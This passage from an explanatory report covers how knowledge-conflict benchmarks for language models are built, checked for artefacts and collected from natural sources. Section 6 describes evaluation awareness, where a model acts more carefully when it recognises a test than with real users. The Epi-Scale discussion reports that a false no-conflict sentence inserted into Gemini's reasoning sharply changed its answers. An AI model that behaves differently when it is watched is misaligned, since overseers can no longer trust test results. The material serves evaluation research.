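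Finally, a tester can make new items at any time. Public test items may end up in the training data of later models, which can then answer from memory. Replacing the names and numbers produces a new set with the same structure. The pharmacy could alter a new batch of leaflets after every update of its assistant, but it would have to wait for new natural conflicts to appear in its files.

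## Checking that models react to the conflict and not to traces of its making

Testers who make hundreds of conflicts usually make them all in the same way, so the examples may share features that have nothing to do with the conflict. For example, a language model might write all the false leaflets for the pharmacy's test and end nearly every one with "Always consult your pharmacist", a sentence that the genuine leaflets lack. The assistant could then identify the false leaflet by its last line without comparing the doses. An artefact like this raises the score, but others lower it, such as clumsy wording that leads the assistant to distrust a passage the test requires it to follow.

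Six checks can expose such problems, and a tester can run most of them before publishing any score.

### 1. Hide part of the item

In a partial-input test, the tester withholds something the model should need, such as the photograph in an image-text conflict or one of two contradictory leaflets. If the model still does better than guessing, the remaining input contains clues to the answer.

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, applied this test to benchmarks in which a model sees a photograph and chooses between its real caption and a slightly different false one. Programs had made the false captions by swapping or shuffling words, producing phrases such as "olives and grapes inside a plate". Hsieh and colleagues scored the captions without the photographs, using Vera, a model that estimates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar-checking model. On 9 of 10 tasks, picking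 the caption with the higher plausibility or grammar score beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

The remedy is to compare a score with both chance and the partial-input score. Guessing yields 50% on a two-choice test, so a model that scores 90% with the photograph seems to gain 40 points from it. If a text-only model scores 80%, the photograph accounts for only 10 of those points, which means it corrected a net half of the text-only model's errors.

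Models newer than CLIP and its variants also do well without images. In *MMGist* (2026), language models given only the text correctly answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% in MMMU, a test of expert knowledge. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, but on other tasks in the same benchmark, scores fell by up to 60 points without them. A tester should therefore report the partial-input score for each type of item, because an average can hide a type that needs no image.

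Traces left in either the text or the image of a test item can reveal the correct response. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined tests in which some questions cannot be answered from the image and the model should decline. It used simple classifiers to identify those questions from the text alone or the image alone. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so 50% means guessing. Classifiers given only the text scored 100% on one set and 99.8% on another, because the makers had removed answer options or used standard templates. Classifiers given only the image scored 84% on a set that paired questions with images from a different source, and 100% on one where masking had left visible marks. *CLASH* avoids such visible marks by leaving its photographs unchanged, but its captions could still carry traces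 of the model that altered them.

Contradictions between texts have the same weakness. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), researchers had three language models write hypotheses, then trained classifiers to label them from the hypotheses alone. The classifiers were right in 86 to 96% of cases, compared with about 33% for random guessing, so they could often recognize a contradiction without seeing the sentence it contradicted.

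A high partial-input score shows that a shortcut exists, but a model may not take it. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* cites earlier work by Srikanth and Rudinger, who found that inference models can do well without the first sentence but still use it when they have it.

A low score can also mislead, because a model may learn the pattern later from training on similar items. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) therefore recommends training a model on some of the test items without their images, then testing it on the rest to see what it has learned beyond memorised answers. On MMMU, this training taught the model little, although GPT-4o had answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without images. GPT-4o's success came from general knowledge rather than a pattern in the test. On VSI-Bench, removing the most predictable questions lowered a trained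 model's score from 44.7 to 32.0 without vision and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the contribution of vision rose from 12.4 to 16.7 points.

This distinction matters for context-memory conflicts, in which the model is supposed to answer correctly even when the document is hidden. It would be worrying, however, if the model could detect from the passage alone, without the question, that someone had altered it. For multiple-choice tests, *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark of questions about images, adds a run in which the model gets the image and the answer options but no question. In a conflict test, such a run would show whether the options themselves lead the model to choose "the information conflicts".

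#### What repairing the captions achieved

Hsieh and colleagues also tried to remove the artefacts they had found. They had ChatGPT write new false captions, telling it to make them sensible and grammatical, and people discarded any that were true of the photograph. For each remaining item, a program subtracted the false caption's plausibility score from the real caption's, and did the same for grammar. It then dropped items until each combination of differences was as common as the same combination with both signs reversed. After this, neither score could be used to tell which caption was real, and both text-only models scored between 49 and 50% on the 7,512 items that remained.

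That result was guaranteed because the program had selected the items with the same two models. The result doesn't rule out cues that neither model measures, so a fair recheck needs a text-only model that played no part in the selection.

Several research groups had trained CLIP on false captions to make it attend to details, and the repair made this training look much less effective. On captions whose words were replaced in the old way, models trained like this scored 94.5%, compared with 77.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 95.3% for humans. On *SugarCrepe*'s replaced words, they scored 88.3%, compared with 84.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Hsieh and colleagues concluded that the trained models had mostly learned to recognise the artefacts.

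*ConMe* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found a further weakness in *SugarCrepe*. ChatGPT had written the false captions without seeing the photographs, so they were often plausible in general but not in the scene shown. For a photograph of a teddy bear next to some boxes in a room, the false caption put a big car next to the boxes. A model can reject that caption just by recognizing a room, without looking for the bear. A text-only test misses this problem because a car next to some boxes is plausible in a street. A tester could check for the problem by replacing the photograph with a phrase such as "a furnished room" and seeing whether the model still picks the right caption.

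### 2. Compare fluency and style

The second check looks for differences in wording between altered and genuine texts. One common measure is perplexity, which shows how predictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token given those before it. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of the natural logarithms of the N probabilities)

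If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. A lower figure means a more predictable text.

The tester calculates the perplexity of each original and its altered version and counts how often the original has the lower value. A result near half suggests that a model can't reliably identify the original by picking the more predictable text. If the original has the lower value in 85% of pairs, a model could do well that way. The altered version can also be the one with lower perplexity. Swapped names tend to make a text less predictable, while text that a model wrote from scratch often has lower perplexity and a more uniform vocabulary than human misinformation, as Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*.

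Part of the difference may come from the conflict itself, because a model that has learned "three grams" will assign a lower probability to "four grams" even in a flawless leaflet. The tester should therefore leave out the answer and compare only the surrounding words.

Perplexity doesn't capture everything about style, so the tester can also ask a person or a model to tell genuine texts from generated ones. The result depends heavily on the length of the text. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) generated 10,000 course reviews to train programs that recognise what students praise or criticise. A model judge, GPT-5.4, compared such reviews with real ones from a public website about graduate computer science courses. It was right 93% of the time for whole reviews but only 60% for single sentences.

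| Text shown to the judge | Share it labelled synthetic |
|---|---|
| Whole real reviews | 15% |
| Real sentences assembled into new documents | 19% |
| Single synthetic sentences | 37% |
| Whole synthetic reviews | 97.5% |

The low figure for the assembled documents shows that mixed topics or slight incoherence didn't trigger the label. Aperstein and Apartsin conclude that each synthetic sentence carries a weak signal and that these signals add up. The judge labelled roughly four in ten synthetic sentences as synthetic, along with about 16% of real ones. A tester who checks a conflict benchmark sentence by sentence may therefore approve documents that are easy to recognise as synthetic when read whole. This risk is greater for fully generated passages, like those in *CONFLICTBANK*, than for a real leaflet with one changed number.

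An earlier round of the same project shows how a judge's accuracy can falsely reassure a tester. In the last of three tests with 30 real and 30 synthetic reviews, the judge was right in 43% of cases, which looks like guessing. But all 26 of its correct answers were for real reviews, because it had called nearly everything real, including every synthetic review. Aperstein and Apartsin did not use this result to claim that the texts were indistinguishable. A tester should report the results for real and synthetic texts separately, and make sure that the judge can recognise at least some obvious fakes.

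Some traces come from the plan of a document rather than its wording. The generator in this project chose praise or criticism independently for each aspect of a course, so only 22% of synthetic reviews covering several aspects expressed the same opinion of all of them, compared with 50 to 72% in three collections of real reviews. A conflict benchmark could have a similar trace if each false leaflet had exactly one wrong number, because real outdated leaflets usually differ from the current one in several places.

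Even a clear difference in style doesn't prove that the tested model relied on it. Genuine texts from different sources differ too. On MAUVE, a measure of how closely two collections of text resemble each other, two real collections of course feedback scored 0.63, while two samples from the same collection scored 0.98. The synthetic reviews scored 0.23 when compared with the real ones.

### 3. Separate the writer from the tested model

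A model may respond differently to text that it wrote itself. Its own phrasing might sway it, or its false claims might fall in the same gaps in its knowledge that affect its answers. The check is to compare results on items from different writers.

Epi-Scale, a benchmark by Chen, Qian and colleagues, takes 2,250 questions and their passages from three existing datasets and presents each passage in both its original form and an altered one. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the alterations, split equally among swapped names, shifted dates, logical contradictions and distracting evidence. A manual check of 200 altered passages found a valid conflict in 92%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the main model tested, and Chen, Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a bias from this overlap.

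A response counted as correct if it gave the true answer despite the altered passage. The researchers compared several prompts, including one with five steps for the model to follow: extract the passage's answer, state its own, compare the two, isolate the claims behind any conflict, and then decide.

| What Gemini 2.5 Flash received | Correct on altered passages |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 44.7% |
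| An ordinary prompt with the passage | 63.0% |
| A prompt that also warned of possible conflicts | 73.5% |
| The five-step prompt with the passage | 78.1% |

Of the 15.1-point improvement over the ordinary prompt, 10.5 points came with a simple warning. The first two rows show that Gemini did better with a misleading passage than with none, so the altered passages must still have helped it to find the true answer. Chen, Qian and colleagues note that many alterations leave other evidence for the answer in place, just as the edited leaflet still mentions six tablets of 500 milligrams. A model can then do well by reading the rest of the passage, which is a useful skill but not the same as keeping a correct stored answer.

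Because generated falsehoods can differ in style from human misinformation, the researchers also gave the model 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with the misconception as the only document. Accuracy was 15.0% with the ordinary prompt and 62.0% with the five-step one. This setup is a deliberate worst case. The study doesn't include a run of these questions without the document, so it's unclear how many answers the misconception changed.

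A rerun with three Claude models checked for same-model bias. With the ordinary prompt, Haiku 4.5 scored 79.0%, Sonnet 4.6 scored 76.0% and Opus 4.6 scored 79.4%, all well above Gemini's 63.0%. Chen, Qian and colleagues consider this consistent with Gemini's alterations working less well on another family of models. But the rerun changed only the tested model, so Claude may simply be better at these questions, whichever model alters the passages.

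Separating the two explanations takes a second writer. In the following invented example, both models write alterations and both answer questions about them:

| | Gemini wrote the items | Claude wrote the items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini answers | 63% | 70% |
| Claude answers | 78% | 71% |

Each model scores 7 points lower on its own items than on the other's. In general:

own-text effect = ½ × [(Gemini on Gemini's items − Gemini on Claude's) + (Claude on Claude's items − Claude on Gemini's)]

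In this example, the result is ½ × (−7 − 7) = −7 points. Any general advantage of one model over the other cancels out, as does any difference that arises because one writer's items are harder for everyone. A result near zero would mean that Claude's lead on Epi-Scale reflects ability. A clearly negative result, like this one, would mean that the benchmark puts Gemini at a disadvantage.

Items written by different language models may still share traces of how they were made, so a tester should include some written by people if possible. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained to label one language model's hypotheses without seeing the premises also worked well on other language models' hypotheses, but much less well on those written by people. Models can also differ in how well they write items. When Aperstein and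 Apartsin gave four model families the same 150 prompts, the intended opinion came through in 76% to 90% of cases, depending on the family.

In the Claude reruns, the five-step prompt raised the three models' accuracy by 2.2 to 4.6 points, compared with 15.1 for Gemini. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the reasoning with a claim that there was no conflict and a promise to trust the document. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, while the Claude models' accuracy barely changed. The inserted sentence combines a false claim with an instruction, so this isn't a clean test. Still, the written steps seem to have determined Gemini's answers but not Claude's.

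### 4. Check how the selection affects the ranking

Benchmark builders often keep only the items that current models get wrong, a practice called adversarial filtering. They have good reason to do this, because a test can barely distinguish models that all score around 90%, and filtering lets people spend their checking time on items that reveal a weakness. *ConMe* began with the problem of high scores, as the seven models that Huang and colleagues tested averaged 88.6% on *SugarCrepe*.

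To make harder questions, they had GPT-4V and four smaller models describe the same photograph. GPT-4V then wrote questions about details that the others had missed. If all four answered a question correctly, the program discarded it. GPT-4V read the smaller models' answers and wrote a second, harder round, and the program filtered again. The average fell to 65.3% on the resulting benchmark, but some models lost much more than others:

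| Model | Used to filter the items | *SugarCrepe* | *ConMe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5-7b | yes | 88.5% | 57.7% |
| LLaVA 1.6-7b | yes | 89.2% | 57.5% |
| InstructBLIP Flan-T5 | yes | 91.4% | 58.5% |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7b | yes | 82.5% | 53.6% |
| InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7b | no | 92.0% | 79.7% |
| Idefics2-8b | no | 85.5% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4V | no, wrote the questions | 91.2% | 80.1% |

All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, so their scores no longer indicate what current models can do, but they still show how filtering affected the ranking. The four models used for filtering averaged 87.9% on *SugarCrepe* and 56.8% on *ConMe*, while the two other open models averaged 88.8% and 74.9%. InstructBLIP Flan-T5 beat Idefics2 by 6 points on *SugarCrepe* but lost to it by 12 on *ConMe*.

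Huang and colleagues emphasise that the new questions are also harder for models that took no part in the filtering, which counts in the method's favour. But filtering alone can create a gap between equally good models. Suppose four models each answer 80% of the items correctly and make their mistakes independently. The filter removes the 41% of items (0.8⁴) that all four get right. Of every 100 items, 59 remain, and each of the four models answers 39 of them correctly, a score of 66%. A fifth model with the same ability and its own independent mistakes still scores 80%. Real models share many mistakes, so the gap would differ in practice, but the four models would usually still be at a disadvantage. The two other models on *ConMe* may also be better at fine details, and the published scores are not enough to separate that from the effect of the filter.

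A tester can measure the effect by saving the discarded items and also ranking the models on the full set. If the order changes, the filtered set is suitable for studying errors but not for deciding which model is best. Filtering with models that aren't being compared also helps, although a model closely related to one used for filtering may still be at a disadvantage.

A conflict can also disappear when a dataset built from an older model's answers is used to test a newer model. ConflictQA, the dataset from Xie and colleagues' study of written counter-passages, stores answers from the models of the time. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) points out that a newer model might not give the same answer as GPT-4 did. In its experiment, every model first answers each question without evidence, and an item stays in only if all of them reach a minimum accuracy. Each remaining passage then contradicts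 an answer that every tested model can give on its own. However, the remaining facts are fairly well known, and models may change their answers about such facts less readily, as GPT-4 did in Xie and colleagues' study.

### 5. Add items without a conflict

Control items show whether a model recognises conflicts or simply reports one every time, a question that the detection scores on *MAGIC* left open. In an invented example, the tester gives two assistants 100 pairs of leaflets that disagree and 100 that agree:

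| | Conflicts reported | False alarms | Mean accuracy on the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 65% |
| Assistant B | 75 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 85% |

Without the control items, A would appear to be the better assistant. An assistant that always reports a conflict would average only 50%.

ConflictBench, the test set in *ConflictScore* (2026), labels a claim "Conflict" if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it, and "No Conflict" otherwise. (It is a different dataset from *CONFLICTBANK*.) The paper reports accuracy separately for each label, so a reader can recognise a model that simply prefers one of them. People who validate the items also need to see examples without a conflict. For *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), two experts looked for contradictions in 140 generated examples, but they received only documents that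 were meant to contain one, so an expert who marked every document as contradictory would have agreed perfectly with the labels.

The controls have to match the conflicts in everything except the contradiction. Epi-Scale's don't quite match, because the clean passages are originals and Gemini wrote the altered ones. A model that distrusted all machine-written text would do well on both halves without detecting any conflict. A better control is a passage reworded by the model that writes the altered ones, with the answer preserved. In the pharmacy example, the tester could have that model change "up to three grams a day" to "no more than three grams in 24 hours". Longpre and colleagues' replacement of "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter" was a control of this kind. If a model reports more conflicts in reworded passages than in equally consistent untouched ones, it is reacting to the rewording.

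Even so, Epi-Scale's clean passages showed a drawback of the five-step prompt, which raised Gemini's accuracy on altered passages from 63.0% to 78.1% but lowered it on clean ones from 84.9% to 67.2%. The two prompts were practically tied at about 72% on the harmonic mean, an average that drops sharply if either accuracy is low. Which prompt is better in practice depends on how often documents really conflict.

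Controls are useful only if they contain no contradictions. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a test in which models search software documentation for planted contradictions. The researchers first removed release notes, changelogs, roadmaps and similar files from the documentation of sixteen projects, because such files contradict the current documentation by design. A model that found these contradictions would have lost marks for a correct answer. The pharmacy's tester would have to remove old leaflets from the control set for the same reason.

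Faulty conflicts can instead make a model's score too low. NQ-Conflict, a test set made for *ConflictRAG* (2026), has 375 items with a conflict and 125 without. A human check of 100 items found that GPT-4o had inserted the intended conflict correctly in 91% of cases. If the same rate holds for all 375 conflict items, about 34 are faulty, and a model may lose marks for answering those correctly. *ConflictRAG* warns of artefacts from the insertion and uses NQ-Conflict only to supplement other datasets.

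### 6. Find out whether the model recognises the test

A model might detect a test and respond more carefully than it would to a customer. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Unlike with the artefacts above, the model may deal with the conflict properly in the test and still behave differently in use. An assistant that detects signs of a test might compare two leaflets line by line, but give a customer the first dose it finds.

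To check whether a model reacts to traces of how a conflict was made, the tester mixes synthetic conflicts with natural ones of similar length and subject. After the model has answered, the tester asks it in a separate conversation how likely it is that the input came from a test. The separate conversation keeps the question from influencing the answer. If the model gives higher probabilities for the synthetic items, it can tell the two apart. It would be more worrying if the model also reported conflicts more often when it rated a test as more likely.

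Such a link may have another cause, since obvious conflicts could both look artificial and be easier to report. A controlled comparison keeps the conflict constant and varies only the signs that the model is being tested. These signs may be in the prompt rather than the documents. No customer would write a prompt like Epi-Scale's ordinary one, which labels the passage "Context" and the question "Question" and asks for a concise answer based on the context. The tester could present the same leaflets once in this format and once in an ordinary chat with a customer. If the assistant reports fewer conflicts in the chat, the benchmark score overstates how well it would do at the counter. The change of format could explain some of the difference, so the tester needs to run the same comparison on control items.

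A model may also recognise a test without saying so, and asking it about tests may lead it to mention them. Aperstein and Apartsin's judge recognised whole synthetic reviews, but it had been told to look for them, so this doesn't show whether a model would notice such text unasked, conclude that it was in a test and change its answer. Epi-Scale's published results don't measure this for conflict items either, so its accuracy figures can't show whether the models would treat the same contradictions differently outside a test.

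## How naturally occurring conflicts are collected and labelled

Natural conflicts contain no traces of an editing program, but a tester has to find them, confirm that the two sides contradict each other and write a question that exposes the contradiction. At the pharmacy, this could mean reading hundreds of leaflets to find a few that disagree. Builders of natural datasets save time by starting where someone has already noticed a disagreement or where one is likely, and this starting point largely determines which conflicts the test includes.

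### Tags left by Wikipedia editors

Wikipedia editors who notice a contradiction but can't resolve it may tag the article. Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024), in *WikiContradict*, gathered about 1,200 articles with such tags, some for contradictions within one article and some for contradictions between two. They then worked as follows:

1. Check the tag against the article, the editor's comment and, if necessary, the edit history and discussion page.
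2. Copy out the two contradictory passages, changing them only so that each makes sense by itself, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. Explain the contradiction and record its type.
4. Write at least one question whose answer depends on which passage the reader uses.

In one item, three monks know the secret recipe for Chartreuse according to one passage, and two according to the other.

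The researchers verified only 130 of 261 tags as valid. From these they produced 253 items, almost two per tag, so many items share a contradiction and the set contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. The researchers spent about 30 minutes on each tag on average. If that average covers all 261 tags, the work took about 130 hours, or about half an hour per finished item.

In 36% of the items, the reader has to infer the conflict. For example, one passage about the sinking of the Lusitania gives the number of survivors, while the other gives 1,959 people aboard and 1,195 deaths, so the reader has to subtract to compare them. Swapping a name or number in a passage rarely produces a conflict like this.

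The researchers scored responses from five models by hand on a small part of the set. They began with 55 items and dropped seven because the inconsistency wasn't clear enough, although these items had already passed the steps above. If the 205 items outside this sample are unclear at the same rate, about 26 doubtful ones remain. A response to the two passages counted as correct only if it presented both answers as contradictory and preferred neither. The results on the remaining 48 items are now history:

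| Correct responses | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that mentions contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, all items | 10.4% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, explicit conflicts | 13.3% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, conflicts that need inference | 5.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, all items | 6.3% | 10.4% |

When the models received only one passage, they answered 83 to 98% of the questions correctly, so they could read the passages. With both passages, most responses were partly correct, meaning that they gave or preferred one of the answers. A response that gives both figures and explains why one is probably a slip would also count as partly correct, although a customer might find it more useful. With 48 items, the margin of error around 43.8% is about 14 points either way, and 17.6% of the conflicts that need inference is three items.

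*Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer result on a similar task. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, conveyed 67.8% of the conflicts with an ordinary prompt and 84.4% when instructed to do so. The two studies used different scoring, so the figures do not measure progress since Llama 3, but a simple instruction made a large difference in both.

Tags mark only the conflicts that an editor noticed and nobody has repaired, and they leave out contradictions between language editions. WikiContradict also has no control items. Its passages average only 43 words, according to Nachshoni and colleagues, which makes a contradiction easier to find than in a pair of full leaflets.

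### Questions sent to a search engine

*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often an ordinary question leads to conflicting pages, which a collection of tagged articles can't show. The researchers took questions that an earlier dataset labels as unambiguous, searched Google for each one and kept up to ten results. Paid workers noted which answer each result supported and chose the answer they thought was correct. In the resulting dataset, QACC, about 25% of the 1,510 questions (roughly 375) had results that supported more than one answer.

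Workers received $0.35 for each question they labelled, which took them just under three minutes on average. At that rate, the whole set would cost about $530, or $1.40 for each conflict found. Only 12 of the 41 workers who took the entrance exam passed it, and each question went to just one of them. One of the researchers checked 50 questions, and agreement with the workers on whether there was a conflict had a Cohen's kappa of 0.615. The researcher and the workers chose the same answer as correct in 88% of cases.

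The 25% figure uses a broad definition of conflict, which counts two results as conflicting if they lead to different answers, even if both answers could be true. For a question about the release of Kendrick Lamar's first album, the results gave July 2011, June 2003 and the end of the 2010s. Some of these dates may belong to different recordings. The share of questions with strict contradictions is therefore probably lower than 25%. The share with conflicting results also varies by type of question, from about 20% of "who" questions to about 40% of "how" questions.

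Another problem with the answer key is that the workers' most common stated reason for choosing an answer was that most of the results supported it. They also considered the source and their own common sense, but seldom the publication date. A model that picks the answer most results support will therefore agree with the key partly because the workers used the same method. If the pharmacy's files held five copies of the old leaflet and one of the new, choosing the majority answer would give the wrong dose.

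Wan, Wallace and Klein used ConflictingQA, a 2024 dataset of questions on which people disagree, to study which features of a text persuade a model. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the dataset was built. A language model wrote controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether unlimited vacation time is good for employees. The researchers used Google to find web pages, and a program decided whether each page supported "yes" or "no". The dataset has 238 questions with about nine passages each. Although a model wrote the questions, the disagreements between pages are natural. However, a mistake by the program could make two compatible pages look like a conflict. The dataset also can't show how common conflicts are, because the researchers wanted questions that would produce them.

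#### Five categories and five expected responses

Cattan and colleagues built the CONFLICTS benchmark from questions in ConflictingQA, QACC and other datasets. It has 458 queries, with an average of 9.2 search results each. They used text from the web pages because Google's short extracts can create false conflicts. For example, the extracts for "When did Toyota first come?" gave years including 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that these referred to different parts of the company's history.

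Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled each query independently and then discussed their differences, and a third reviewed the result. To save reading time, they could look at answers that Gemini 1.5 Pro had drawn from each page, with instructions to disregard any that seemed invented. Each query belongs to one of five categories, and the category determines what counts as a good response:

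| Category | Queries | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | A clear answer without alternatives |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers without presenting them as a dispute |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the different positions neutrally |
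| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Give the latest answer and, optionally, mention older ones |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the inaccurate page and answer from reliable ones |

If an old painkiller leaflet gives a different dose limit from a new one, a pharmacy's AI assistant should give the new limit. If studies disagree about whether the painkiller helps with migraine, the assistant should describe the disagreement. A test that rewards every mention of a conflict would encourage the assistant to present the outdated limit as a valid alternative.

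The researchers count 297 queries (65%) as conflicting, including those with complementary information, which they define as answers that one person can accept at the same time. Without those, 182 queries (40%) are conflicting.

Only five queries in CONFLICTS involve misinformation. Cattan and colleagues suggest that misinformation is rare among the top ten results because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. Their example may not involve an attempt to mislead, since the wrong release date, 30 May 2017, is the date the season ended according to another result. A good score on CONFLICTS is therefore almost no evidence that a model can handle planted falsehoods. The researchers also caution that the mix of categories reflects their choice of queries and may not match what search engines return.

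With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode gave the expected type of response to 68.3% of the queries. The rate was 83.3% for queries with complementary information but only 36.2% for those with conflicting opinions, where models tended to present only one view or lean heavily towards it. When the prompt named the correct category, the rate for conflicting opinions rose to 87.9%. The model could describe a dispute fairly, but it often failed to identify which questions required this.

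#### Newer results on the same queries

In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on naming each query's conflict category. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right for 70.0% of 406 queries. The best published result from 2025 was 65.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on all 458 queries, but that model scored 60.7% when Khatri and colleagues reran it with the original prompt. The score may have dropped because Google had changed the hosted model or because the original paper doesn't specify some settings. On the same 406 queries, the newer model was 8.6 points ahead of the older one, almost twice the 4.7-point gap between its score and the published figure.

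Khatri and colleagues also removed all publication dates from the search results. This made no significant difference to Gemini 3.8 Flash or to any of the 11 smaller classifiers in the study. Gemini's recall of outdated information was 69.1% with dates and 67.3% without. The researchers think models recognise old pages from their content, such as the words "former" or "as of". An edited copy of a current leaflet would lack such clues.

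The quality of the responses is harder to compare across the two studies because of problems with scoring, which using authentic web pages does not prevent. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking gave the expected kind of response to 65.7% of the queries in 2025, but to 87.9% in the rerun. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the judge both times, but with different instructions, and Khatri and colleagues note that their judge was more generous. It agreed with people on 92 of 100 responses, but 90 of those responses were acceptable, so approving every response would have done nearly as well. Adding a category predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash to the prompt raised the score by 3.7 points according to this judge, but lowered it by 1.5 points according to a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a drop that could be due to chance.

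### Claims with evidence on both sides

Fact-checking datasets often link a claim to sentences that support it and sentences that refute it, so they already point to possible conflicts. Nachshoni and colleagues used two of these datasets for NatConfQA. One pairs climate claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and the other pairs health claims with evidence from summaries of coronavirus research.

A program first selected 188 claims that had evidence on both sides. Two students then confirmed that the evidence was contradictory, wrote an open-ended question about it, listed the possible answers and marked each pair of answers as conflicting or compatible. Where possible, they added a yes-or-no version. The researchers supplied the full passage around each evidence sentence, so each question comes with an average of 5.6 passages of about 250 words each. The final set has 269 items with a conflict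 and 408 control items, which came from claims without refuting evidence.

The students worked for 52 hours in total, less than five minutes per item, which cost roughly $730 at about $14 an hour. This is far cheaper than checking Wikipedia tags, but only because the fact-checkers had already found and sorted the evidence. The researchers had people do the writing because even strong models often reported conflicts where none existed or wrote questions that failed to bring out the real ones. A third worker checked 40 items and accepted 93% of the answers and 92% of the conflicting pairs.

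With an ordinary prompt, the eight models, all from 2024 or 2025, conveyed between 37.8% (GPT-4o) and 67.8% (o3) of the conflicts. Asking them to point out conflicts added between 7.5 and 27.6 percentage points. This helped less on the hardest questions, which had both conflicting and compatible answers. The average on these rose from 46.0% to 53.3%, compared with 54.5% to 71.3% on yes-or-no questions. A model may therefore detect a disagreement without identifying which answers it affects.

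On the controls, four models scored above 90 with an ordinary prompt on F1, a measure of answer quality that combines completeness and precision. When the prompt told them to look for conflicts, their scores fell by up to 5.5 points. The drop does not show how often the models reported a conflict where there was none. The controls are also probably about less contentious matters than the conflict items, since no evidence refutes their claims, so the two sets may differ in more than the contradiction.

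A person examined 160 responses to the conflict items and found errors in half of them:

- In 42% of cases, the model chose one answer and left out the conflict.
- In 17%, it merged the answers into a general statement, for example by averaging numbers.
- In 13%, it invented information that reconciled the two sides.
- In 5%, it didn't answer the question.

These categories account for only 77% of the errors. Averaging the pharmacy leaflets' limits of three and four grams would produce a dose of 3.5 grams, which neither leaflet supports. A scoring program that only checks whether the response matches one of the leaflets would not detect that averaging caused the error.

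The method is limited to subjects that fact-checkers have covered. Few fact-checkers will have investigated the date on a medicine leaflet or a shop's opening hours, though a customer might ask about either.

### Photographs that models confuse

Natural material can also be adversarial. For *NaturalBench* (2024), researchers searched a collection of ordinary captioned photographs for pairs that two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, had matched to the wrong captions, for example by assigning one photograph's caption to the other. They found about 2,000 pairs, and people discarded around 800 in which one caption described both photographs. ChatGPT then wrote questions with a different answer for each photograph, and the researchers kept an item only if two people agreed on the answer. The remaining 1,200 pairs yielded 3,600 combinations of a photograph and a question, and a second collection brought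 the English total to 7,600.

The photographs are unaltered, but because of how they were selected, the score doesn't estimate how often a model misreads photographs in general. *NaturalBench* is meant to test models in general, and most of the models tested, though not BLIP-2, took no part in the selection. But many of the others use a version of CLIP to process images, so they may share its blind spots.

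In each group, the model answers two questions about each of two photographs. OpenAI's o3 answered all four correctly in 55.1% of the groups, compared with 92.1% for humans and 6.3% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 47.3% and GPT-4o 39.6%. The gap was smaller on single questions, where o3 scored 86.1% and humans 97.5%. The group score is better at revealing when a model gives the same answer whatever the photograph shows. When the researchers forced GPT-4o to divide its answers evenly between the two options, its group score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. Much of its difficulty therefore came from a preference for certain answers.

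These items contain no conflicts in the strict sense, because two photographs can show different things without contradicting each other. A tester could swap the captions to create image-text conflicts, but those conflicts would be synthetic even though the photographs and captions are authentic.

### Accounts from the discarded part of the web

In August 2026, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, introduced ElephantBench, which tests whether a model has learned more than one account of a fact. They looked for disagreements in web pages that a quality filter for training data would discard, since rare facts often survive only there. Comparing every page with every other would have taken too long, so they proceeded as follows:

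1. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, gave each page a topic label, and a program paired pages that shared a topic or mentioned the same name or event.
2. The same model read both pages of each pair and decided whether they agreed, conflicted or concerned different facts.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote two questions for each of 4,127 conflicts, one that named the subject and one that only described it.
4. Another model, GLM-5.2, searched the web for independent support for each answer.
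5. The researchers reviewed what was left and removed duplicates.

Only 1,094 of the 8,254 candidate questions were kept, and they come from 402 underlying conflicts. The tested model has no access to the pages and receives only the question and an instruction to give every value it remembers if reputable sources differ.

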